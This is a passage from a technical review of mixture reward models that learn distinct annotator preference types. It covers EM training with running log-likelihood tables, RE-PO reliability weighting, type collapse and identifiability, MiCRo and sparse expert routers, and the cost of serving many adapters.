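A random sample of the annotator's pairs gives an unbiased estimate of the inner sum, after scaling for the sample size. But γᵢₖ is a nonlinear function of all the annotator's choices, so computing it requires every pair.

One solution is to sample whole annotators. In the cost example, each annotator has 100 pairs, or 100,000 tokens, which is too much to hold in memory with activations. The developer can still process the pairs in small groups without scoring them twice:

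1. For each type, add up the gradients of log pₖ over the annotator's pairs in a temporary buffer, and add up the log probabilities themselves.
2. After the last pair, compute the responsibilities from the totals.
3. Multiply each type's buffer by its responsibility and add the result to the batch's gradient.

This gives the exact gradient for that annotator because γᵢₖ is a single number that multiplies the whole sum for a type. With rank-16 adapters, a 32-bit buffer takes only about 170 MB per type. With full 8-billion-parameter models, even a 16-bit buffer takes 16 GB per type. If the types shared a trained backbone, this procedure would need a separate backbone gradient for each type and would lose the saving from running one backward pass for all of them.

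Whole-annotator batches also mean fewer updates. A batch of 16 annotators has 1,600 pairs, so an epoch has about 63 updates, compared with 6,250 when a batch has 16 pairs. Adapters seem to train better with small batches, so this is a real disadvantage. If a type has 1% of the annotators, about 85% of the 16-annotator batches also contain none of its members. Sampling whole annotators suits datasets in which each person labeled only a few pairs, such as PRISM, which has about four comparisons per person.

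### A running table of log-likelihoods

For long histories, it is more practical to keep a table of the latest log probability of every choice under every type, along with each annotator's totals. With soft weights, training already scores every pair under all K types, so each batch can refresh its own entries without extra forward passes. The responsibilities then come from the annotator's whole history, even though the batch contains only one or two of their pairs.

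In the pseudocode below, N is the number of annotators, and `value` means the plain number, without a gradient.

```
total[i][k] = 0           for every annotator i and type k
last[n][k]  = 0           for every pair n and type k
resp[i][k]  = starting responsibilities
w[k]        = average of resp[i][k] over annotators

for each random batch of pairs:
    for each pair n in the batch, labeled by annotator i:
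        for each type k:
            logp[n][k]  = log sigmoid(r_k(chosen) - r_k(rejected))
            total[i][k] = total[i][k] + value(logp[n][k]) - last[n][k]
            last[n][k]  = value(logp[n][k])

    for each annotator i in the batch:
        new  = softmax over k of (log w[k] + total[i][k])
        w    = w + (new - resp[i]) / N
        resp[i] = new

    loss = -average over pairs n of
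            sum over k of resp[annotator of n][k] * logp[n][k]
    take one optimizer step on loss
```

The table starts at zero because a log probability of zero under every type, meaning a probability of 1, gives no evidence about the annotator's type. During the first epoch, the totals therefore give the posterior from the pairs scored so far, and the developer doesn't need an initial pass to fill the table. As in the other designs, the rewards must already differ a little when training starts.

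The update of w is incremental EM. It replaces one annotator's old contribution with the new one, so w always equals the average of the stored responsibilities, and there is no step size to choose.

In the cost example, the table has 100,000 × 5 entries, which take 2 MB as 32-bit numbers, and the annotators' totals take another 20 KB. With 10 million pairs and 20 types, the table would take 800 MB, which still fits in ordinary computer memory. Repeated additions and subtractions accumulate rounding errors in the totals, so it makes sense to store them in 64 bits and recompute them from the entries once per epoch.

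For separate models, the table eliminates the E-step pass, which takes 5.6 GPU-hours per round. With soft weights, this cuts five rounds from 111 to 83 GPU-hours. Hard assignment saves much less because it trains only one type on each pair and leaves the other four entries unchanged. Refreshing those entries would take four extra forward passes per pair, which is most of a full E-step. Skipping pairs with tiny weights also leaves entries unchanged.

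Most entries are out of date at any moment. If every epoch uses a new random order, an entry is a little over half an epoch old on average, and the oldest are nearly two epochs old. A full E-step at the start of each epoch also leaves responsibilities half an epoch old on average, so the table keeps them about as current without the extra pass. But the table mixes scores from different stages of training, so the resulting responsibilities aren't the exact posterior under any single set of parameters. An update that relies on stale entries can lower F, so the Neal and Hinton guarantee doesn't apply.

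Early in training, staleness probably makes the responsibilities too uncertain, because older entries were computed with less specialized rewards. Those rewards give choice probabilities closer to 0.5, which are weaker evidence about an annotator's type. Later, stale entries can delay an annotator's reassignment to another type after the rewards change. Running a full E-step every few epochs shows how outdated the table is. If many annotators' most likely types differ from those in the table, the learning rate is probably too high for how often the table is updated.

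The table also reduces one kind of overfitting. In the first epoch, the rewards used to score each pair have not yet trained on it, so an annotator can't be assigned to a type just because that type's reward memorized the labels used for the assignment. A separate E-step after the epoch would score every pair with rewards already trained on it. The advantage shrinks in later epochs.

If memory permits only one model at a time, the same idea works by filling the columns in turn. The developer trains type 1 for an epoch and records its log probabilities, then does the same for the other types. Once all five columns are complete, the developer uses them to compute the responsibilities for the next epoch. This needs no scoring pass, but it updates the responsibilities only once per round.

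### RE-PO: EM over annotator reliability

RE-PO (Robust Enhanced Policy Optimization), by Cao and colleagues, runs EM during language-model training and keeps a record for each annotator, but for a different purpose. It assumes that each pair has one correct answer, which annotators sometimes get wrong. The hidden variable is whether a label is correct, and each annotator has a reliability η, the probability that they label a pair correctly.

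Suppose the policy gives probability p to the annotator's choice. The E-step computes the probability c that the label is correct:

c = ηp / (ηp + (1 − η)(1 − p))

The M-step trains the policy on the label with weight c and on the opposite label with weight 1 − c. If p = 0.2 and η = 0.9, then c = 0.69, so the annotator's label mostly overrides the model's own prediction. With η = 0.6, c falls to 0.27, and the opposite label gets most of the weight.

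Mathematically, this is a mixture of two types with opposite rewards, and each annotator has their own mixture weights. It needs only one policy because the second reward is the negative of the first. The E-step needs no extra forward passes because training already computes p.

Recomputing every reliability from the whole dataset would be expensive, so Cao and colleagues update them after each batch:

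η ← (1 − α)η + α × (average c of the annotator's labels in the batch)

This has the form of online EM with a constant step size, α = 0.1. The squared step sizes don't have a finite sum, so the estimates keep fluctuating. If an annotator usually has one label per batch, their estimate mostly reflects their last 20 or so labels.

The main test with real annotators used MultiPref, a dataset with labels from 227 people. Cao and colleagues compared ordinary DPO with its RE-PO version on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges the trained policy's answers against reference answers. The win rates below include AlpacaEval's correction for answer length.

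| Win rate | DPO | DPO with RE-PO |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 28.8% | 31.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36.7% | 41.1% |

EM with annotator-level parameters can therefore run inside ordinary minibatch training of models this size and improve the result. It's less clear how much the annotators' identities contributed. On another dataset, which had no annotator identities, RE-PO used one reliability for all the labels, and Mistral's win rate still rose from 28.5% to 35.5%. A run on MultiPref with one shared reliability would have isolated the contribution of the identities, but the reported comparison is only with ordinary DPO.

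The choice of α is also based on results from the dataset without identities, where 0.1 gave 35.5%, 0.01 gave 30.1% and 1.0 gave 31.1%. In those runs, every label in a batch updated the same number. With hundreds of annotators, each update averages far fewer labels, so the best α is probably smaller.

Reliability is a poor description of people with different preferences. Someone who consistently wants what the majority rejects looks like an annotator who makes many mistakes. If their estimated reliability falls to 0.2, RE-PO gives 80% of the weight to the opposite of their choice whenever the policy favors neither response. A type mixture would use the same choices to train a reward for people like them.

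The update extends to K types. A developer could give each annotator their own mixture weights, use them to compute responsibilities for each pair, and move the weights toward those responsibilities after each batch. This would require storing only K numbers per person. But it would also change the model, because the same person could judge some pairs as one type and others as another, so their combined choices would be weaker evidence for a single type.

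## Why types fail to separate, and what helps

Every training loop described so far relies on the K rewards becoming different, but often they don't. In component collapse, several types learn the same reward, or nearly all the data is assigned to one type. The near-uniform responsibilities in Mix-DPO and the duplicate heads in MiCRo are mild examples. The main causes are initial symmetry between the types, a feedback loop that favors whichever type is ahead, and too little information about who belongs to which type.

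### Symmetry at the start of training

Types that start with the same reward and mixture weight get the same responsibilities, as EM-DPO's identical policies would without k-means. Their heads then receive the same gradient at every step and stay identical, no matter how long training runs or how large the dataset is. A randomly initialized gating network can make the heads diverge because it gives them different mixture weights on different prompts.

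Low-rank adapters come close to the same trap. Because B starts at zero, all the rewards start out identical if the heads do. The gradient for A is zero too, since it contains B as a factor. Only B moves in the first step, and its gradient depends on A, which is random and different for each type. If G is the gradient of the loss for W, a step of size ε changes type k's weights by

−ε G AₖᵀAₖ

Every type moves toward the same pooled objective, but through its own random set of r directions, where r is the adapter's rank. For two rank-16 adapters with 4,096 input dimensions, these directions hardly overlap. The adapters' weights soon differ greatly, even though the adapters still make nearly the same predictions. Developers should therefore measure separation by comparing scores, not weights. Adapters that start from the same random seed don't separate at all.

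A tiny initial difference is enough if the data amplify it. Take two equally common types with linear heads η + δ and η − δ, where δ is small. Let gᵢ be the gradient of annotator i's log-likelihood at η, and let Hᵢ be the usual logistic-regression curvature, the sum of p(1 − p)ddᵀ over their pairs. Splitting the heads changes the annotator's log-likelihood by about

½ [(gᵢ · δ)² − δᵀHᵢδ]

The heads move apart in directions where the sum of this quantity over annotators is positive. Squaring gᵢ · δ produces one term for each choice and one for each pair of choices by the same person. If the shared reward already predicts the population's average choice correctly, the single-choice terms cancel against Hᵢ on average. That leaves the pair terms, which are positive on average when the same person keeps departing from the population average in the same way.

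With one choice per person, there are no such products, so nothing pushes the heads apart. With m choices per person, the push per comparison is proportional to m − 1, so ten choices separate the heads nine times as fast as two.

### How one type takes over

Suppose types A and B both have a mixture weight of 0.5, but A starts out slightly better at predicting people's choices. The geometric mean of the probabilities assigned to those choices is 0.65 for A and 0.60 for B.

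| Choices per person | A's likelihood relative to B's | A's responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 0.69 |
| 100 | about 3,000 | 0.9997 |

With 100 choices per person, the first E-step assigns nearly everyone to type A, including people whose tastes B would have fitted better after some training. B then receives almost no gradient, A improves further, and A's mixture weight rises toward 1. Long histories help once the rewards roughly match the types, but before that they cause nearly everyone to be assigned to whichever type has a small lead in general quality.

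Starting every type from the same pooled reward removes most of this lead, as long as something else breaks the symmetry. A developer can also keep the initial assignments fixed for the first epoch, so that each type has time to learn from its own members.

Tempered responsibilities are another option. They raise the likelihood to a power τ between 0 and 1:

γᵢₖ ∝ wₖ Pᵢₖ^τ

With τ = 0.1, someone who has made 100 choices gets a responsibility of 0.69 for type A instead of 0.9997. τ then rises gradually to 1 during training. This technique is used in other mixture models but seems untested in mixture reward models.

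Too much tempering merges the types. Suppose one half of the annotators picks the longer response 80% of the time and the other half picks it 20% of the time, and the heads see only which response is longer. Repeating the calculation for nearly identical heads shows that they separate only if

τ > 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.09(m − 1))

This threshold is 0.03 for people with 100 choices, 0.24 for 10 choices and 0.74 for 2. A τ of 0.1 is therefore safe for long histories but would pull the heads back together if everyone had made 10 choices.

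### How much evidence a pair provides

Suppose an annotator's true type gives a probability of 0.8 to their choosing the first response, and the only other type gives it 0.3. If they choose it, the log odds in favor of the true type rise by log(0.8/0.3) = 0.98. The other 20% of the time, the log odds fall by log(0.7/0.2) = 1.25. The average gain is

0.8 × 0.98 − 0.2 × 1.25 = 0.53 nats

where a nat is the unit of log-likelihood with natural logarithms. Ten such pairs provide 5.3 nats on average, or odds near 200 to 1. Luck still matters: the evidence favors the wrong type for 20% of annotators with one pair and for 3% with ten.

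Similar types need much longer histories to separate. With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, a pair provides only 0.02 nats of evidence, so reaching the same odds takes about 265 pairs. Pairs on which the types agree provide no evidence. If two types disagree on one pair in ten, an annotator must label about 100 random pairs to provide ten informative ones. Showing annotators more of the pairs on which the current rewards disagree yields more evidence from the same number of labels.

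These figures assume that the rewards are already known, but training has to learn them from the same choices. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) simulates choices from a Bradley-Terry mixture with known parameters, then checks whether fitting the model recovers them. It did in most settings, but failed when many types had highly correlated scores or when noise dominated the choices. People who agree about most things resemble the correlated case, so a developer would do well to run the same check with realistic numbers of annotators and pairs before paying for labels.

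### One two-way choice per person

In one common situation, even unlimited data don't help. Chidambaram and colleagues consider people who each make a single two-way choice. Half of them have the reward b · φ(x, y), and half have the exact opposite, −b · φ(x, y). For a pair whose scores under b differ by z, the share of people who choose the first response is

½ sigmoid(z) + ½ sigmoid(−z) = ½

because sigmoid(−z) = 1 − sigmoid(z). This holds for every pair and every b, including b = 0, so the data look the same whether people disagree fiercely or don't care at all.

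The problem isn't limited to even splits. If 60% of people have b and 40% have −b, then

0.6 sigmoid(z) + 0.4 sigmoid(−z) = 0.2 sigmoid(z) + 0.8 × ½

A population in which 20% have b and 80% are indifferent would make exactly the same choices.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* that pairwise choices determine a mixture of two Bradley-Terry types over at least five items, except for a set of parameters with zero volume. *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026) distinguishes this generic identifiability from strict identifiability, which allows no exceptions. Exactly opposite types are among the exceptions, whatever their shares. Nearly opposite types may be identifiable in principle but would probably take an enormous amount of data to tell apart. The theorem also assumes exact choice probabilities for every pair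 of items, while preference datasets often have only one label per pair. *Learning an arbitrary mixture of two multinomial logits* (2020) has a similar result for choices from larger sets and leaves the case of more than two types open.

### Three-way and repeated choices

Offering a third answer can reveal the split. Suppose b gives long, medium and short answers scores of 2, 0 and −2, and people choose each answer with probability proportional to e^score. People who score answers by b choose the long one 87% of the time, the medium one 12% and the short one 2%. For people who score by −b, the long and short percentages are swapped. Together, the two halves choose the medium answer 12% of the time, while an indifferent population would choose it 33% of the time.

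Chidambaram and colleagues apply a 2012 econometrics theorem that generalizes this. With at least three options and one choice from each of infinitely many people, the data determine the whole distribution of b. The theorem requires that the features vary in every direction around zero, that people's preferences be independent of which options they see, and that extreme preferences be rare enough for the distribution's moments not to grow too quickly. It does not identify each person's b, and one three-way choice is still weak evidence about the person who made it.

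Asking the same person more than once also works. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) compares how often two people disagree about a pair with how often one person contradicts their own earlier answer. Lasting differences between people account for the gap. In the 80% and 20% groups described above, two people disagree 50% of the time and individuals contradict themselves 32% of the time. If everyone were indifferent, both figures would be 50%. Repeated labels can't reveal how many forced choices hide a tie or a refusal, but the paper shows that an option to abstain can.

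Their guarantees require a lot of data if each pair is analyzed separately. When the true value of persistent disagreement on one pair is 0.1 away from a threshold, the bound requires about 15,000 repeated labels and 61,000 single ones to decide with 95% confidence whether it is above the threshold. In simulations with larger gaps, 512 single labels and at most 64 repeats were enough. A reward model can also combine evidence across different pairs, so the repeats don't need to involve the same question.

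Chidambaram and colleagues are less optimistic about collecting many two-way choices per person, because recovering someone's own vector b takes at least as many varied pairs as b has entries. For the linear heads described earlier, that would be 4,096 pairs. Ten informative pairs per person can be enough for a type mixture, because it learns K vectors from everyone's choices and only has to decide which one fits each person. With a budget of 100,000 comparisons, collecting 100 pairs from each of 1,000 people is far more useful than collecting one pair from each of 100,000.

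### EM-DPO on simulated personalities

Chidambaram and colleagues tested three-way choices on MPI, a set of 990 phrases such as "act wild and crazy", each scored on one of five personality traits. They simulated users with three personalities. P1 and P2 are exact opposites, each making up 30% of users, and P3 makes up the other 40%. Each user made only one choice, picking the phrase that fit them best from two or three options. True Label DPO is again given each user's group.

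| Accuracy | P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla DPO, one policy | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| EM-DPO, two options | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| EM-DPO, three options | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| Cluster DPO, two options | 54.4% | 54.7% | 58.4% |
| Cluster DPO, three options | 56.0% | 56.2% | 59.1% |
| True Label DPO | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

With two options, EM-DPO averages 53.3% on the opposed personalities, barely above the single policy's 52.2%, which is consistent with the proof. With three options it reaches 58.4%. That closes only about a quarter of the gap to True Label DPO, so identifiability in theory does not yet give good recovery in practice.

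The evidence is modest. If each figure comes from 256 examples, the five-point gain from the third option is less than twice its standard error. A choice among three options also carries more information than a choice between two, which may be why Cluster DPO improves as well, even though it sorts users by text alone. On P3, the single policy beats every method that isn't given the groups.

### Better starting points

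EM can settle at a saddle point, such as the symmetric one above. Chidambaram and colleagues initialize EM with k-means and suggest demographic data or a language model's judgments as alternatives. All three break the symmetry. But clusters based on text may reflect what people were asked about rather than what they prefer, so it is safer to cluster people by the rewards that fit them.

Evidence from a different field suggests that initialization can matter more than other design choices. In *Hierarchical Exponential-Gaussian Mixtures for Watch-Time Distribution Prediction* (2026), which fits mixtures to how long people watch videos, removing the structured initialization lowered a measure of ranking accuracy from 0.719 to 0.684, while adding an entropy penalty lowered it only to 0.715. By contrast, *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) reports largely stable results across starting values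 for the reliability of workers who label comparisons. That model starts all workers at the same reliability, which does no harm because each worker has different data. K types that all train on the same data lack this advantage.

Running EM from several starts and choosing the result with the highest likelihood usually works, but not always. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) uses EM to estimate the reliability of language models in an ensemble. In one setting, 247 of 250 runs reached the same solution, and the other three had log-likelihoods about 9,600 nats lower. In another setting, every split of the data had a degenerate solution that gave the strongest models very low reliabilities, yet its log-likelihood was 33 to 114 nats higher than that of the usual solution. Comparing restarts on held-out choices and checking that their types make sense is therefore worthwhile.

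### MiCRo's entropy penalty

The term that Shen and colleagues use to pull MiCRo's weights toward uniform is an entropy penalty:

0.5 × Σₖ wₖ(x) log wₖ(x)

averaged over the training pairs. It keeps every head in use, but it does nothing to make the heads differ, since identical heads with equal weights satisfy it perfectly. It also discourages the gating network from sending different prompts to different heads.

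The penalty also distorts the shares of rare types. Suppose there are two types with constant weights, and it's clear that one of them produced 1% of the pairs. Minimizing the loss with this penalty gives that type a weight of 11%. The extra weight may protect a rare type early in training, but a developer who wants accurate shares should reduce the penalty to zero before training ends.

### An audit of expert reward models

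Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, tested whether a different training objective could separate the heads. They kept MiCRo's architecture, calling its heads experts and its gating network a router. Their "sparse" version adds three terms to the mixture loss:

- A sparsity term lowers the entropy of the weights on each prompt, so that the router relies on few experts at a time.
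- A balance term raises the entropy of the average weights over a batch, so that all experts get used.
- A diversity term lowers the squared correlation between the experts' score differences, so that they judge pairs differently.

The first test used 36,000 comparisons of Reddit answers from academic, professional, cooking and fiction forums. The models had five experts and were not given the category labels. Purity is the share of an expert's 50 most strongly routed test prompts that come from the category assigned to that expert. Specialization is an expert's accuracy on its category minus the average accuracy of all experts on that category. An entropy of 1 means uniform weights.

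| Average of three runs | Accuracy | Entropy per prompt | Correlation between experts | Purity | Specialization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single head | 70.7% | – | – | – | – |
| Plain mixture | 72.9% | 0.996 | 0.594 | 60.8% | −0.4 |
| MiCRo | 72.6% | 1.000 | 0.525 | 50.3% | 0.2 |
| Sparse mixture | 70.2% | 0.157 | 0.010 | 84.8% | 5.6 |

Changing only the objective raised purity from 60.8% to 84.8%. The sparse mixture also found all four categories in every run, while the plain mixture found two-thirds of them on average and MiCRo found 42%. MiCRo's penalty had made its weights completely uniform, and its purity of 50% isn't far above what random routing would give, since 41% of the test prompts are academic.

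The separation lowered accuracy by 2.7 points compared with the plain mixture. Wang and colleagues attribute this mainly to the router, which often fails to give the best expert the most weight on academic and professional questions.

They also varied the strength of each term in single runs, which shows how the terms interact:

| Sparsity, balance, diversity | Accuracy | Entropy per prompt | Entropy of average weights | Correlation | Purity | Specialization |
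|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 70.7% | 0.991 | 0.993 | 0.556 | 74.4% | −1.0 |
| 0.5, 0, 0 | 70.2% | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.743 | 54.8% | −0.6 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 71.4% | 0.087 | 0.984 | 0.782 | 43.2% | 0.1 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 2 | 69.6% | 0.200 | 0.986 | 0.011 | 85.6% | 5.8 |
| 1, 0.5, 2 | 70.5% | 0.161 | 0.166 | 0.007 | 92.0% | 1.4 |

The sparsity term alone sends every prompt to one expert. Adding the balance term spreads the prompts out, but the experts remain nearly identical. Only all three terms together produce experts that are all used and differ from one another.

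Accuracy and purity, two of the usual measures, fail to detect these problems. Accuracy hardly changes when the model collapses onto one expert, and a nearly collapsed model has the highest purity in the table. Purity is also noisy. The plain mixture scores 74.4% in this run but averages 60.8% over three runs. The changes in correlation and specialization are therefore stronger evidence of separation than the headline purity figure.

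Further tests show that the separated experts are useful. On RPR, giving more weight to the expert associated with an attribute corrected 4.2 percentage points more of the initially wrong choices than the same change in the best alternative. On 36,000 comparisons from preference-700K, with 20 experts, specialization rose from 0.1 to 15.1, and accuracy fell by only one point. Five human raters found the groups of prompts significantly more coherent, but their automatic descriptions weren't significantly better.

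Wang and colleagues then adapted the preference-700K routers to seven RPR attributes, with 50 examples each. The sparse mixture's accuracy rose by 25.8 points to 72.1%, while the plain mixture's rose by 9.6 points to 53.5%. With an 8-billion-parameter backbone, the sparse mixture reached 80.2% and the plain mixture 65.9%. When training used comparisons from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots, the sparse mixture's advantage was only 0.5 points (79.2% against 78.7%).

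The main limitation in separating preference types is that the router receives only the prompt. The audit shows that a better objective can separate subjects such as cooking and fiction, but it doesn't test whether that objective can separate people who want different answers to the same question.

The diversity term could even hurt in that case. It squares the correlation, so it penalizes exactly opposite rewards as much as identical ones. It also pushes apart types that rightly agree about most pairs. A safer version for a type mixture would penalize only correlations close to +1.

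### Choosing the number of types

Chidambaram and colleagues chose the number of types, K, with a validation set that contains many choices from a few varied users. Accuracy showed no trend with K, but reward margins peaked at K = 4 or rose only slightly beyond it, so they used four types for both datasets. Four matches the number of countries in the opinion data, but the personality data have only three true types. Their measure also uses the best policy for each group, which favors larger K.

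Splitting each annotator's own choices gives a fairer test. The developer fits the mixture on, say, 80 of a person's 100 choices, computes their responsibilities from those 80, and scores the other 20 with

log Σₖ γᵢₖ ∏ⱼ pₖ(i, j)

where j runs over the held-out choices. An extra type raises this score only if the model can both learn a useful reward and tell whom it suits. If the score stops rising at K = 1, the data don't support a mixture.

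Extra types also cause problems. Shen and colleagues found that a larger K made it harder to train MiCRo's second-stage router, which then needed more labeled examples. When Wang and colleagues raised the number of experts from 10 to 50, specialization fell steadily, while the match between experts and their descriptions peaked at 30. Even with the diversity term, some of their 20 experts had routing weights with correlations above 0.9.

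### The case against EM

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, object that EM-DPO "introduces significant complexities and lacks guarantees", and that identifying the types requires extra assumptions. They look for a loss that directly trains one policy to maximize the average reward across types.

Their two alternatives also need information about annotators. One corrects DPO for the variance of rewards across types. They estimate this variance from pairs of choices by the same person. The other needs a label from every type on every pair, and trains only on pairs where all the types agree. They prove that with more than three types, any consistent loss of this kind must discard the pairs where types disagree. This can remove most of the data. For example, if two types choose one response with probability 0.8 and a third type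 chooses the other with probability 0.8, all three agree only 16% of the time.

In an experiment with three simulated types that preferred long, short or medium-length text, this loss raised a reward model's agreement with the true average reward from 89.6% to 93.9%. But Shirali and colleagues had to know the types to build the dataset. They also concede that training separate rewards and then averaging them may be more practical when those rewards can be identified from the data. A type mixture tries to do this without type labels.

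Complexity is a weaker objection to EM in minibatch training, where EM adds little more than a table of log-likelihoods and a weighted loss. Poor identifiability comes from the data, so replacing EM with another optimizer wouldn't fix it. Having two or more choices per person helps with any method.

The lack of a global guarantee is a more serious problem. EM never lowers the likelihood, but it can still stop at a solution where two types are identical or one is empty. Ordinary reward-model training has no global guarantee either, but a poor run usually has lower accuracy. A collapsed mixture can be as accurate on average as one whose types separated and still fail the minority it was meant to serve, so a developer has to check each type's share, the correlations between the types' rewards, and the held-out score for each annotator.

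## Scoring responses and placing new users with a trained mixture

Once a mixture passes those checks, its rewards stay fixed. It can then score new responses and estimate which type each new user belongs to. At this stage, the only compute needed is for running the models.

### The cost of K scores

Training or ranking for one known type takes only that type's reward. Ranking candidates for every type takes all K. So does training one policy for the worst-off type, as MaxMin-RLHF does by maximizing

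minₖ E[rₖ(x, y)]

where the average is over prompts and the policy's responses.

In the cost example, one pass of the 8-billion-parameter backbone over a 500-token prompt and response takes 8×10¹² operations, or 0.02 seconds. Suppose reinforcement learning produces 1 million responses, each needing five scores.

| | Weights in memory | Passes per response | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models | 80 GB | 5 | 28 |
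| Adapters, all layers | 16.4 GB | 5 | 28 |
| Adapters, top 30% | 16.1 GB | 2.2 | 12 |
| Shared backbone, five heads | 16 GB | 1 | 5.6 |

Loading five separate models at once would fill an 80 GB GPU, leaving no memory for scoring. A developer can load them one at a time to rank a stored set of responses, but that is awkward in reinforcement learning, where all five models must score each batch before the next update.

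Optimizing the worst-off objective can take less compute, because only the type with the lowest average reward affects the update. The developer could score a tenth of the responses under all five types to find that type, then score the rest under it alone. This averages 1.4 passes per response instead of 5.

Deciding which type is worst off is a bigger problem, because each type's scores have an arbitrary zero point and shifting it can change which type comes last. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) addresses a similar problem in training one policy on many users' rewards. It replaces each raw score with the average probability that the user would prefer that outcome to others in the data. For a language model, the natural version is the average probability that a type would prefer the response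 to each of a few reference responses to the same prompt. Each type's score then lies between 0 and 1 and no longer depends on the arbitrary zero point.

### Serving many adapters at once

Merging an adapter into the backbone is efficient when a whole dataset needs the same type. But a live service gets requests for different types at once, so merging would require switching weights between batches or keeping several full copies of the model.

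Sheng, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *S-LoRA*, avoid both. They keep all adapters in the computer's main memory and copy to the GPU only those the current batch needs. Requests for different adapters then share a batch, much as training examples do in ALTO. They measured the following rates on one 80 GB A100, with a 7-billion-parameter Llama and rank-8 adapters.

| Requests per second | 5 adapters | 2,000 adapters |
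|---|---|---|
| S-LoRA | 8.05 | 7.61 |
| Separate merged copies | 2.04 | out of memory |
| PEFT, switching between batches | 0.88 | not tested |

Going from 5 adapters to 2,000 lowered throughput by only 5%, because the number of adapters active in any one batch stopped growing.

Current software still slows down when a batch uses many different adapters. *LoRazor* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this on H100 GPUs with a September 2026 release of vLLM, a widely used open-source model server. With 256 requests in a batch, raising the number of distinct adapters from 8 to 128 increased the time per generated token from 22 to 49 milliseconds for a 3-billion-parameter Llama, and from 36 to 80 for Mistral 7B. This happens because vLLM reserves GPU work for each adapter as if it served the whole batch, so an adapter with 10 requests gets 16 blocks of 16 rows when it needs only one. Sizing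 the work to the actual requests raised throughput by a factor of 2.3 to 2.4 at 128 adapters. At 4 adapters, all of LoRazor's changes together gained only 4% and 12%, so a five-type mixture probably loses little from this problem.

These experiments involved generating text, so they are most relevant when each type is a DPO policy. A reward model reads the whole response in one pass, so the overhead may differ. vLLM can also run reward models with adapters. Its *Features* page lists adapters as fully compatible with pooling models, which return a vector or a score instead of text. According to vLLM's *LoRA Adapters* page, each request specifies its adapter, and requests for different adapters run in parallel up to a configured limit. The developer submits each response K times to get all K scores, so scoring still takes K passes.

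*Activated LoRA* (2025) offers a way to avoid most of those passes. An ordinary adapter changes the intermediate results that a transformer caches for each token, so vLLM keeps a separate cache per adapter by default (*Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA*, 2025). An Activated LoRA adapter switches on only partway through the text, so the cached results before that point match the base model's. Several adapters can then reuse one cache, for instance to check the same output in several ways.

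For a mixture, the backbone could process the 500 tokens once, and each type's adapter could process a closing instruction of, say, 10 tokens. Five scores would take 550 token-passes instead of 2,500. The types could then differ only in how they use features computed by the frozen backbone. This is still more flexible than a linear head, because each adapter can attend to any part of the response. No published experiment seems to have tested this with preference types.

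### Placing a user from a few choices

If a new user has labeled some pairs, the developer applies the responsibility formula with the rewards and mixture weights fixed, which amounts to an E-step for one person. Ten choices involve 20 responses, so a mixture of five types needs 100 passes with adapters, which take about 2 seconds, or 20 passes with shared heads, which take 0.4 seconds. If all new users answer questions from the same survey, the developer can score its pairs once and store the K score differences for each pair. The developer can then place each user with a few additions, without running the language model.

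As in training, pairs that the types disagree on provide the most evidence, so they make the best survey questions. In simulated control tasks, Poddar and colleagues asked the questions expected to reveal the most about each user and reached the same performance with half as many questions.

When a user's type remains uncertain, the developer can rank responses by Σₖ γₖ rₖ(x, y). The arbitrary zero points don't affect this ranking because they shift every response to the same prompt by the same amount. After each further choice, the developer multiplies the current responsibilities by the probability of that choice under each type, so the ranking can improve as the person uses the system.

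### MiCRo's router

A user who hasn't labeled any data may still have stated what they want. MiCRo's first-stage gating network takes only the prompt as input, which often isn't enough to identify the user's preferences. For example, one prompt in the RPR dataset is a request for a house layout in HTML and CSS, and only the accompanying context shows that the user wants clear, easy-to-follow instructions.

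In MiCRo's second stage, Shen and colleagues freeze the heads and retrain the gating network, now called the router, on 50 labeled comparisons per attribute. That makes 250 for HelpSteer2 and 450 for RPR. Training repeats three steps:

1. Put the context c before the prompt x and compute the router's weights, fₖ(x, c).
2. Compute the probability pₖ that each head gives to the labeled choice, and set a target weight proportional to fₖ pₖ^(1/τ).
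3. Train the router to predict the targets.

The rule for the targets comes from Hedge, an online learning algorithm that moves weight toward the experts with the smallest losses. With τ = 1, the rule is exactly the responsibility formula, with the router supplying the mixture weights. Shen and colleagues set τ to 0.001 on HelpSteer2 and 0.0001 on RPR. At 0.001, if two heads start with equal weights and give the right answer probabilities of 0.80 and 0.79, the first gets about 290,000 times the weight of the second. Almost all the weight for each example therefore goes to the head most confident in the right answer, which isn't always the head that is right most often.

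The table compares the result with other models. HyRe, a method from 2024, reweights the heads of an ensemble using 16 labeled test examples per attribute.

| Average accuracy | HelpSteer2 | RPR |
|---|---|---|
| Single head | 0.763 | 0.659 |
| Ensemble, best head | 0.744 | 0.763 |
| Mixture with constant weights | 0.760 | 0.784 |
| HyRe | 0.733 | 0.682 |
| ArmoRM, 8 billion parameters | 0.711 | 0.840 |
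| MiCRo with its router | 0.783 | 0.822 |
| MiCRo's heads, reweighted by HyRe | 0.788 | 0.897 |

The router beats constant weights by 2.3 points on HelpSteer2 and 3.8 on RPR. Small gaps on RPR deserve some caution, because a separate experiment on the number of labels gives 0.841 for the same 50 examples per attribute. Heads trained on HelpSteer2 also transfer to RPR, where they reached 0.813 with a router, compared with 0.775 for a single head trained on the same data.

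Labeled choices worked better than stated context. Reweighting MiCRo's heads with HyRe gained another 7.6 points on RPR. On HelpSteer2, HyRe's accuracy on every attribute equals that of one of the five heads, so the labels appear to have only selected a head. However, this approach needs labels for every attribute or user it adapts to, while a router can handle a new user immediately.

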